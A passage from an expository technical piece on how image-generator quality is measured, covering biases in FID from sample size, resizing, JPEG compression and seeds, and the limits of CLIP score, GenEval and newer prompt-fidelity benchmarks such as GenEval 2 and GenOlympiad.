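Nobody knows the true FIDs, so Chen and colleagues used RTD on 300,000 images per generator as the reference. This could favour RTD, but RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 images when they used FID∞ as the reference. RTD fails at 10,000 images because about 6,000 images are too few to estimate even a rough covariance matrix of 2,048 features. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for 50,000 images and VALE for smaller samples. Each takes at most about two seconds once the features have been computed.

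Using a different feature space doesn't remove the excess. In the same tests, the ordinary DINOv2 distance was too high by 6.9 with 50,000 images and by 41 with 10,000. KID and CMMD don't have this excess, but they are still noisier with small samples.

### How often the excess changes a ranking

Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare generators by ordinary FID, even with equal sample sizes, looks too strict for recent ImageNet models. Across the seven generators that Chen and colleagues tested, the error of ordinary FID had a standard deviation of only 0.13 with 10,000 images and 0.03 with 50,000. Most of the excess therefore cancels when two models are compared on the same number of images. With 50,000 images each, the remaining error is unlikely to reverse a gap of more than about 0.1 points.

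Other evidence suggests that differences in sample size usually leave rankings unchanged. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compared scores from 25,000 and 50,000 images for eight sampling set-ups. The smaller sample raised FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but the ranking stayed the same. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compared generators of chest X-rays within demographic groups. With features from a network trained on medical images, correcting for sample size left the winner unchanged in 41 of 42 groups.

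An excess that is the same for both models doesn't change the difference between their scores, but it shrinks the ratio, which can make an advance look smaller. At 512×512 pixels, the published FIDs are 2.41 for the GAN StyleGAN-XL and 1.21 for the diffusion model DDO/EDM2-L, a difference of one halving. Using RTD on 300,000 images, Chen and colleagues report 1.75 and 0.64, a difference of 1.4 halvings. Ordinary FID therefore understates progress when scores are low. The effect is small for the older ImageNet scores because they are higher. Subtracting 0.63 from the scores of both BigGAN-deep and ADM-G only increases the gap between them from 0.60 to 0.67 halvings.

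StyleGAN-XL's published FID at 64×64 pixels is 1.51, but its corrected FID is higher, at 1.94. Removing an overestimate should lower a score, so something else in the measurement probably differed too.

### Aliasing

The step that resizes every image to 299×299 pixels for the Inception network is often suspected of distorting FID. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shrunk to half its width, averaging neighbouring pixels gives an even grey, which is how the stripes would look from further away. Keeping every second pixel instead gives solid black or solid white. This kind of error is called aliasing, and in photographs it causes jagged edges and noisy-looking hair.

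To avoid aliasing, software has to average over a wider area the more it shrinks an image. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python library PIL does this, while the widely used FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch average over a small fixed area however much they shrink the image.

They measured the effect on 1024×1024 portraits from FFHQ and from StyleGAN2. In the first two columns of results, the reference set is the real portraits resized with PIL's bicubic method, and the other set is resized with the method named in the row. In the last column, both sets are resized with the row's method.

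| Resizing method | Real portraits | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2, same method for both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The FID between two copies of the same real portraits was 4.36 only because PyTorch had resized one copy and PIL the other. The same mismatch raised StyleGAN2's score from 2.98 to 7.45. A team can easily make this mistake by downloading reference statistics that someone else computed with a different library.

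Resizing real and generated images with the same method removes most, but not all, of the problem. StyleGAN2 scored slightly better with the cruder methods, probably because aliasing destroys some of the detail that distinguishes real portraits from generated ones. On MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, the score fell from 65.3 with PIL's bicubic method to 57.5 with PyTorch.

Aliasing arises only when software shrinks an image. The standard ImageNet comparison uses 256×256 images, which are enlarged slightly to 299×299 for FID, so resizing at that step is much less of a concern. But researchers may already have shrunk the training photographs. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ to 256×256 pixels in several ways, trained StyleGAN2 on each version and used PIL's bicubic resizing to compute FID for all of them. The average FID over three training runs was 6.21 with photographs shrunk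 by PIL and 5.13 with photographs shrunk by PyTorch. The PyTorch photographs were visibly rougher, yet the model trained on them got a better score, perhaps because pictures with less detail are easier to imitate.

### JPEG compression

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail and colour information that people barely notice, but the Inception network detects the loss. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256×256 FFHQ portraits at JPEG quality 75, PIL's default, the compressed portraits had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, even though the two versions look alike to a person. By comparison, faces generated by StyleGAN2 score around 3.

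Compression can also improve a score. The church photographs in the LSUN collection are stored as JPEGs of quality 75, so a good imitation has to include the compression marks. A StyleGAN2 trained on these photographs reproduced the marks only partly. Its images had an FID of 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved them without loss. Saving them as JPEGs of quality 87 supplied some of the missing marks and lowered the FID by 13%, to 3.48. On FFHQ, whose photographs are stored without loss, compressing the generated images only made FID worse.

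When Parmar and colleagues wrote, the FID scores of recent models on FFHQ typically differed by less than one point. A poor choice of resizing library or file format could therefore change a score by more than the difference between a new model and its predecessor. In two of their experiments, switching between an aliased and a clean resizing method changed which model or training checkpoint scored best.

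Their remedy is a shared program called Clean-FID. It resizes images with PIL's bicubic method, which averages over a wider area the more an image is shrunk, and it includes reference statistics for common datasets. They also advise researchers to store training images as PNG, a lossless format.

Some evidence suggests that these corrections improve rankings. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) generated 32×32 images with a model that assigns each image an exact probability, then trained other models to imitate it. This let them measure each imitator's error directly, as a KL divergence. Ordinary FID ranked about 85% of model pairs in the same order as KL divergence did, Clean-FID about 90%, and FID∞ slightly more. The study covers only tiny images, and none of the imitators was a GAN or a diffusion model.

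### Seeds and class labels

FID also varies by chance, even when the procedure is fixed. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a relative of diffusion models, on ImageNet with different random seeds, and drew ten sets of images from each. The best score was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69. The standard deviation of FID was 0.14 when they drew new images from one trained network and 0.44 when they retrained the network. The usual error bars, which come from repeated sampling, therefore miss most of the uncertainty. Dufour and colleagues regard FID gaps of less than about 1.3% as inconclusive.

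*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) follows an established practice of sampling three times and reporting the lowest FID. Given the variation that Dufour and colleagues measured, this would lower a score of 34.7 by only about 0.12 on average.

The choice of class labels can matter more. Some teams pick an ImageNet class at random for each of the 50,000 images, while others generate exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that the balanced version lowers FID by up to 10% but barely changes the DINOv2 distance. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) found that it improved the FID of every method tested. According to *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), the advantage may be about 0.1 points, and many earlier papers don't make clear which version they used.

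### Which comparisons across years hold up

Scores computed against different reference sets don't belong in one series. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that extra denoising steps generally improved individual images, but FID improved with some reference sets and worsened with others.

The procedures behind zero-shot COCO FID vary a good deal, even though the scores look like a single series. Ramesh and colleagues plotted DALL-E's FID after blurring the real and generated images by different amounts. They also found that FID improved when they generated more candidates per caption and used another network to choose among them. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) used 30,000 validation photographs as its reference set, whereas *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* used the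 full validation set for Imagen. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) follows a later protocol, shrinking the generated images to 256×256 pixels with PIL and computing the score with Clean-FID.

If the constant of 41,000 from ImageNet also holds for COCO, the $1/N$ rule gives a rough estimate of how much sample size matters. Errors in the reference set add to the excess in the same way as errors in the generated set, so using 30,000 reference photographs instead of all 40,504 would raise FID by about 0.35. Using 10,000 captions instead of 30,000, as *FisherDistill* does in some of its comparisons, would raise it by about 2.7. The rule doesn't cover the effects of cropping, resizing or choosing the best of several candidates. A gap of one or two points between COCO scores from different papers, including those of 2021 and 2022, is therefore weak evidence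 that one model is better.

Researchers know about this problem. *CoRe* (2026) lists COCO scores from several papers with the protocol used for each, and leaves out models whose scores came from picking the best of several images per caption.

ImageNet scores at 256×256 pixels are easier to compare. Dhariwal and Nichol released their evaluation code and reference statistics for the entire training set, and *Adversarial Flow Models* still uses both. When papers share this code and generate 50,000 images, their evaluations differ mainly in class labels and random seeds, which together could account for a gap of roughly 10%. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain the 34% gap between BigGAN-deep and ADM-G, although bias in the Inception features still could.

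Large gaps between scores remain despite errors from sample size, resizing and compression, so these errors don't justify dismissing the whole record. A team that has the models or their saved images can remove most of the remaining error by rescoring everything with one script, as Stein and colleagues did for their 41 models.

Even with a shared script, some teams may search harder than others for a low score. Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance scale of their 25 networks, using about 14 FID evaluations for each set of images, and the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4 without any further training. That is 2.2 halvings, far more than the switch from BigGAN-deep to ADM-G produced. They also cite earlier work on GANs in which most of the reported gains disappeared once every method received the same amount of tuning.

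## Whether the image matches the prompt

Zero-shot COCO FID uses one generated image for each of 30,000 captions. Suppose someone then shuffles the captions, so that nearly every image has the wrong one, and a picture of a bus, for example, goes with a caption about a birthday cake. FID stays exactly the same, because the images haven't changed and their Inception features still have the same mean and covariance.

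A better feature space or statistical summary wouldn't help. KID, CMMD, precision, recall and Chamfer distance also compare images only with other images, so shuffling the captions leaves their scores unchanged. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) make the general point that a system can produce a set of images comparable to the reference set even if the individual images are poor responses to their prompts.

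In practice, FID does depend weakly on the prompts, because the captions determine the mix of subjects. If a model drew a cat whenever a caption asked for a dog, its output would contain too many cats and FID would rise. But errors that cancel out across the set barely change FID. Suppose half the captions ask for a black cat with a brown dog and the other half for a brown cat with a black dog. A model that always swaps the colours gets every image wrong but still produces the right number of each kind of picture. A large improvement in prompt fidelity could therefore leave FID unchanged.

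### CLIP score

Papers on text-to-image models often report CLIP score alongside FID, because FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training pushed the lists for a matching image and caption to point in the same direction, and the lists for mismatched pairs to point in different directions.

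Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric:

$$\text{CLIP score} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

Here $v$ is the list of 512 numbers for the image and $c$ is the list for the caption. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches them to fill the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3, for example, gives a score of 0.75. A model's CLIP score is the average over all its images and their prompts.

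Hessel and colleagues designed CLIP score to grade captions for a given photograph, and researchers later used it to grade images for a given caption. The original evidence is good, but it concerns captions. On several collections of human ratings, CLIP score matched people's judgments more closely than earlier metrics did, even though those metrics could also use four or five captions written by people. Another test paired each of 32,000 photographs with its true caption and a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption got the higher score 87% of the time.

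CLIP score would clearly drop if someone shuffled the captions. When Hessel and colleagues compared a correct caption with a wrong one, both written by people, the correct one scored higher in 99.3% of pairs. When both captions were correct, the score agreed with the majority's preference in only 56.5% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement must be a matter of taste, since the best rival metrics reached only about 65%. Still, CLIP score is much better at detecting a wrong subject than at grading images that are all roughly right.

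None of these tests changed the word order. "A horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" contain the same words, and CLIP's training did little to teach it to tell them apart. CLIP was trained to match each image with its own caption among many unrelated ones, and detecting a horse and an astronaut is usually enough to do that.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Google's paper on Imagen, provides some indirect evidence of this weakness. The team trained diffusion models that received the prompt through either CLIP's text network or T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. On COCO captions, the two versions had about the same FID and CLIP score. The team then trained larger versions and tested them on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts. Raters thought the images from the T5-XXL version fitted the prompts better in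 all 11 categories, which include colours, counting and positions. CLIP's text features apparently lose some of the information in complicated prompts, and a score built on those features can't recover it. The paper also notes that CLIP is ineffective at counting.

### FID against CLIP score as guidance rises

Guidance affects FID and CLIP score differently, so one trained model can produce many pairs of scores. The Imagen team generated images at 13 guidance scales from 1 to 10, computed both scores at each, and plotted them as a curve. Stronger guidance raises CLIP score, but beyond a fairly low scale it also makes the images more saturated and less natural, and FID gets worse. Along most of the curve, improving one score therefore worsens the other.

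FID is best near the low-guidance end of the curve. Imagen's published FID of 7.27 was measured with a guidance scale of 1.35, where 1 means no guidance, in the network that makes the basic 64×64 image. (The network that enlarges the image used a scale of 8, because strong guidance improves FID there.) Yet the paper describes Imagen as using relatively large guidance scales, since these give a better balance of image quality and fit to the prompt. The published FID therefore probably describes images that match their prompts less well than the ones the team would choose to show.

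A fair way to compare two models is by their CLIP scores at the same FID. By this standard, enlarging Imagen's text network helped more than enlarging its diffusion network. Changing the sampling also helped, without retraining. At high guidance scales, the predicted pixel values go outside the range an image can have, and the colours become garish. Rescaling the values at every denoising step raised the CLIP score significantly, while FID stayed about the same or improved.

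A history of image generation based on each model's lowest FID can miss improvements in how well images match their prompts. If a new model has the same lowest FID as its predecessor but a much higher CLIP score at that FID, the plot of FID shows no progress.

However, the curve is only as reliable as its two scores. Guidance exaggerates whatever the network associates with the prompt, so the CLIP score may keep rising after the images stop getting more accurate.

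### When generated images outscore real photographs

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP score with human ratings on 1,000 COCO captions. They generated an image for each caption with four models and added the real photographs. Three paid workers used a five-point scale to rate how well each image matched its caption.

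| Source of the images | Kind | CLIP score | Human rating of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | GAN | 0.82 | 3.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Diffusion | 0.78 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | – | 0.76 | 4.78 |
| CogView2 | Transformer | 0.68 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | Diffusion | 0.68 | 2.96 |

People thought the real photographs matched the prompts best, but LAFITE and Stable Diffusion both had higher CLIP scores than the photographs. LAFITE's lead comes from its training objective, which includes CLIP. Projected GAN similarly got a flattering FID because it trained against an ImageNet classifier. A team can gain a similar advantage without any training by generating several images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest CLIP score.

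Stable Diffusion's lead over the photographs is harder to explain, since its image network wasn't trained to raise CLIP score. This may be because a generated picture shows little beyond what the caption mentions, whereas a photograph of a real street or kitchen contains many other things that make its features less similar to the caption's. Otani and colleagues conclude that CLIP score is saturated, meaning it can't distinguish Stable Diffusion's images from real photographs, although people can.

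CLIP score has some value here, since it and the human raters both place LAFITE and Stable Diffusion above CogView2 and GLIDE. But from LAFITE to Stable Diffusion, CLIP score fell by 0.04 while the human rating rose by 0.62. A plot of the best CLIP score over time would therefore show LAFITE, a GAN, in the lead and would not show the improvement that people noticed.

### Checking a prompt part by part

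A single similarity score can't show what is wrong with an image. More recent tests split the prompt into parts and check them. If the prompt is "two red suitcases to the left of a blue chair" and a model draws two red suitcases and a blue chair but puts the suitcases on the right, these tests can show that only the position is wrong.

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced the best-known test of this kind in *GenEval* (2023). It uses an object detector, a network that finds objects in an image and outlines them. On the example, its checks would work like this:

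1. The detector looks for suitcases and chairs, and finds two suitcases and one chair. The objects and their number are correct.
2. For each object, the program masks the background and uses CLIP to name the colour of what remains. The colours are correct.
3. The program compares the coordinates of the boxes around the objects. The suitcases are to the right of the chair, so this check fails.
4. One failed check is enough to fail the image, which scores 0.

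GenEval's own 553 prompts are simpler than this. They fall into six groups: one object, two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, a position, and a different colour for each of two objects. The overall score is the average of the six groups, so it can hide large differences between them. According to *DraCo* (2025), the 2023 diffusion model SDXL scored 98% on single objects, 39% on counting and 15% on positions, for an overall score of 55%.

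Other tests put questions about the image to a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe the two most popular methods. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as how many suitcases there are. The vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

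$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. VQAScore uses only one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt. Its score is the probability that the vision-language model assigns to "Yes".

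Kamath and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. They use one question for each part of the prompt and record the probability of the correct answer instead of scoring each part right or wrong. The ordinary average of these probabilities estimates how many parts are right. The geometric mean, the $N$-th root of the product of the $N$ probabilities, falls further than the ordinary average if any part is wrong, and is meant to estimate whether the whole image is right.

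The example prompt has six parts: two, red, suitcases, left of, blue, chair. The table shows the scores for the faulty image, assuming the vision-language model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for each of the five correct parts and 0.10 for the position. These probabilities and the VQAScore value are made up.

| Method | What it checks | Score for the faulty image |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Nothing in the prompt | None for a single image |
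| CLIP score | Overall similarity | Probably close to that of a correct image |
| GenEval | Objects, number, colours, box positions | 0 |
| TIFA | Six questions | 0.83 |
| VQAScore | One question about the whole prompt | 0.30 |
| Soft-TIFA, ordinary average | Six probabilities | 0.81 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Six probabilities | 0.65 |

Each method has its own weaknesses. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO and covers only its categories, so it would not be able to detect a cube. A suitcase under a table is likely to fail the position check because the two bounding boxes overlap too much. The program also has trouble with the colour of objects that have holes, such as a chair with an open back, because some of the background shows through. In TIFA, the language model may not generate questions about every part of a long prompt. VQAScore does not show which part of the prompt the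 image fails to match.

Kamath and colleagues compared the question-based methods by measuring how often a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one. This happened 91.6% of the time for TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, so all three are good at ordering images. Their absolute scores are less reliable. The geometric mean gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a 2025 Google model, a score of 44.6, while people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct. The score is higher because an image with one clear mistake still gets partial credit, 0.65 in the example.

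### Judges that fall behind the models

When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human judges were unanimous. Kamath and colleagues checked whether this was still true two years later. They generated images for all 553 prompts with eight models and asked three people about each image.

| Model | Year | GenEval's automatic score | Share correct according to people |
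|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The automatic score is within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but almost 18 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. From the first row to the last, the automatic score rises by 31 points and the human score by 51, so the automatic score hides about two fifths of the progress. It also ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, whereas people rank it first.

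Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. Newer models draw tables in other ways, and the detector labeled one of Bagel's tables a bench. Correct images failed because they differed from the detector's training data.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a way of steering image models towards the parts of a prompt, found the same kind of error. GenEval had failed 227 of the paper's images, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them matched the prompt. This result fits the human study, although the audit couldn't find images that GenEval had wrongly passed, because it covered only the failed ones, and GPT-5.5 may itself have passed some images that don't match the prompt.

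Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of the same vision-language model, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each generation's scores matched human judgments well for image models older than it and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less, perhaps because a question about one suitcase is easier than a question about a whole scene. Kamath and colleagues warn that it may drift too. *DynEval* (2026) presents a test aimed at failures that existing automatic judges miss or score inconsistently.

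This drift makes recent progress look smaller than it is. Prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands a short prompt into a detailed description before the image model receives it, can make progress look larger. With rewritten prompts, the human score of Flux.1-dev on GenEval rose from 73.1 to 95.3. If an older model gets the original prompts and a newer one gets rewritten ones, part of the apparent progress in image generation comes from the language model.

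None of the eight models is a GAN, and the oldest dates from 2022. Their GenEval scores therefore cover only the period after diffusion models arrived, and can't show whether that arrival brought a break in how well images match their prompts.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

GenEval has little room left to show improvement, and harder tests have replaced it. When Kamath and colleagues used rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the images correct for each of the four strongest models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

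GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". It covers 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and counts up to seven. Models draw objects very well but have trouble with counts, positions and actions. Qwen-Image, for example, got 99% of objects right but only 60% of positions.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) goes further, with 801 prompts that are hard even for the strongest models. One is for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. An automatic judge first checks each image against some easy questions, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, the judge draws boxes or lines on the image and checks that they are in the right place, then a program does the counting or geometry. On 117 such questions, this raised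 the judge's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%.

The strict score is the percentage of images that pass every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by program | 40.5 | 56.1 |

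The last row shows GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that wrote code to draw each picture. It was the most accurate system in the test, although an automatic judge rated its pictures less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5. Language models can also help image models. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, a bigger gain than OpenAI's image models had made over their last three releases (from 5.2 to 14.9).

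How large an advance appears depends heavily on the test. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 93% on GenEval when people judge the images, 31% on GenEval 2 and 5.5% on GenOlympiad. Its successor, Nano Banana Pro, could have gained at most seven points on GenEval, but it more than quadrupled the strict score on GenOlympiad.

GenOlympiad probably overstates such leaps, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models. Older and weaker models score near zero, so the first model to do noticeably better stands out. The researchers acknowledge that the test offers little information about weaker models. A smaller problem could make the leaps look smaller than they are. The judge leaves out images on which it can't place its boxes and lines reliably, which happens much more often with weak models. If the omitted images are mostly bad, the weak models'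 scores are too high.

### Can all-or-nothing scoring create a jump?

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress on a prompt's individual requirements look like an acceleration, as it can with language models' answers. If a prompt makes five independent requirements, a model that meets each one 60% of the time gets 8% of images fully right, and a model that meets each one 90% of the time gets 59% fully right.

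GenEval 2 makes it possible to check how much this matters for real models, because Kamath and colleagues' human judges marked every part of each prompt separately. If every part succeeds independently with probability $p$, and there are equally many prompts of each length from three to ten parts, the expected share of fully correct images is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} p^n.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the share of correct parts. All figures are percentages for prompts without rewriting.

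| Model | Year | Parts correct | Whole images correct | Whole images predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 33.7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 45.3 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 64.5 | 14.0 | 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 67.8 | 14.3 | 12 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 67.0 | 15.3 | 11 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 71.7 | 16.0 | 15 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 82.0 | 26.8 | 30 |
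| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 36 |

The prediction is crude but never off by more than five points. From 2022 to 2025, the share of correct parts grew 2.5-fold and the share of correct images 12-fold. Simple multiplication explains most of the difference, so we don't need to assume that the models acquired a separate skill of putting everything together. The formula overestimates the share of correct images for the two best models, probably because their errors are concentrated in numbers and positions. A model that is nearly perfect on objects but weak on positions fails most prompts that contain a position, even if its average score is high.

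The choice of score also affects when progress seems to have been fastest, even when the images are the same. For the best model of each year in the table, the share of correct parts rose by 12 points in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, so by this score progress slowed in the last year. The share of correct images rose by 2, 11 and 16 points, so by this score progress was still speeding up.

Progress was faster in 2024 than in 2023 whether one counts parts or whole images, and also on the human scores for GenEval. But the list includes only SDXL from 2023 and leaves out closed systems of that year such as DALL-E 3, so the slower progress in 2023 may reflect the choice of models.

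All-or-nothing scoring matters less when there are few requirements. GenOlympiad's prompts have only 2.2 hard questions on average, and its strict and relaxed scores show similar progress across four releases of OpenAI's image models. The strict score went from 5.2 to 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9, and the relaxed score from 14.9 to 15.8, 23.4 and 29.6. Both barely changed at the second release and rose clearly at the next two, so strict marking didn't create that pattern. The relaxed score isn't a fully independent check, though, because a single failed easy question sets both scores to zero.

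## Saturation on COCO and ImageNet

How much a generator can still improve its FID depends on the real-image baseline, the FID of a separate set of real photographs. Researchers have measured this baseline for both COCO and ImageNet.

### The baseline on COCO

*Make-A-Scene* reports an FID of 2.47 between COCO's training and validation photographs and calls this a loose practical lower bound. It is loose for two reasons. If the sampling-error constant of 41,000 from ImageNet also holds for COCO, two perfectly matched sets of 82,783 and 40,504 photographs would score about 1.5 by chance alone. A generator also has an advantage over the training photographs, because it receives the validation captions and so roughly reproduces the validation set's mix of subjects. A generator can therefore score below 2.47 without its images looking better than photographs.

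By this standard there was plenty of room in 2022. Imagen's 7.27 was still 1.6 halvings above the baseline.

But much of that room for improvement may have little to do with how good the pictures look. Along with the caption, Make-A-Scene can take a map that marks where the people and objects are. Adding these maps lowered its FID from 7.55 to 4.69, closing 56% of the gap to the baseline. The maps show outlines as well as positions, so part of the gain probably comes from better drawing. The rest comes from arranging the scene the way a COCO photographer would have, which few users care about.

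### COCO photographs in the training data

The version of Make-A-Scene that scored 7.55 was trained on COCO. *Make-A-Scene* also reports scores for versions of its own model and the GAN LAFITE that were not trained on COCO.

| Model | FID without COCO training data | FID with COCO training data | Difference in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 26.94 | 8.12 | 1.7 |
| Make-A-Scene | 11.84 | 7.55 | 0.6 |

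The two models are 1.2 halvings apart in FID without training on COCO and almost equal with it. Training on COCO can therefore improve FID by more than many advances in model design and hide most of the difference between two models. The 1.7 halvings for LAFITE are less certain because its versions may differ in other ways too.

COCO's photographs come from Flickr, so models that train on images from the web are likely to have seen some of them. When the DALL-E team removed the overlapping photographs from the reference set, FID hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that DALL-E scored well by copying them. DALL-E may still have learned something about the general look of COCO from these photographs, because it had already trained on them. But accidental overlap probably helps much less than deliberate training on COCO's photographs and captions together, so the differences in the table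 are best read as upper limits on the effect of accidental overlap.

Even the 11.84 may reflect some training on COCO, which the paper lists among the training data for the networks that convert Make-A-Scene's images and maps into tokens.

### Improvements that COCO can't register

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) argues that COCO is a poor sample of what people want from an image generator. Its captions describe amateur photographs of everyday scenes, whereas people arguably use these systems mainly to picture things that no camera could capture. The paper compares the COCO caption "The pantry door of the small kitchen is closed" with prompts from users of the team's web app, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist". A model could get much better at generating imaginary scenes like this one without any change in its COCO score.

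FID also barely reflects higher resolution, because the Inception network's 299×299 input has less than a tenth of the pixels of a 1024×1024 image.

Make-A-Scene's development shows both the usefulness and the limits of FID. The team added four components one at a time and asked people to compare each new version with the previous one on 500 image pairs, with five raters per pair.

| Component added | FID before | FID after | Majority votes for the new version's image quality |
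|---|---|---|---|
| Scene maps | 18.01 | 19.16 | 57.3% |
| Extra attention to faces | 19.16 | 14.45 | 63.6% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 14.45 | 7.55 | 76.8% |
| 512×512 images and extra attention to objects | 7.55 | 8.70 | 62.0% |

People preferred the new version at each of the four steps. FID dropped sharply at the two steps with the largest majorities, so it was still informative about big improvements in early 2022. But FID got worse at the other two steps, where the improvements were smaller. One of these was the move to higher resolution.

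### SDXL

A clearer reversal came a year later with *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a diffusion model whose main network was three times the size of those in earlier Stable Diffusion models. Users picked their favourite of four images, one from each of four systems. SDXL with an extra network that refines details won 48.4% of the comparisons, SDXL alone won 36.9%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.9% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 won 6.7%.

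They then generated images for 10,000 COCO captions and plotted FID against CLIP score at several guidance scales. SDXL had the worst FID of the three models, and its CLIP score was only slightly better. The small sample affects all three models about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the ranking.

Measured by COCO FID, the Stable Diffusion series got worse in 2023, but users' votes showed a clear improvement. The improvement wasn't only in style, since SDXL also got more prompts right than Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the human check of GenEval by Kamath and colleagues.

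The votes and the FID scores may measure somewhat different abilities. Podell and colleagues illustrate SDXL with prompts such as a propaganda poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, which has no counterpart in COCO. SDXL could be much better at posters without being any better at imitating snapshots of kitchens. Its FID would then be accurate, but COCO FID would be a poor guide to overall progress in image generation.

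### A correlation of −0.900

Podell and colleagues present their result as support for an earlier finding by Kirstain and colleagues, who reported a correlation of −0.900 between FID and human preference on COCO captions. That correlation is less general than it looks, but taken at face value it would mean that FID ranks models in nearly the opposite order to people.

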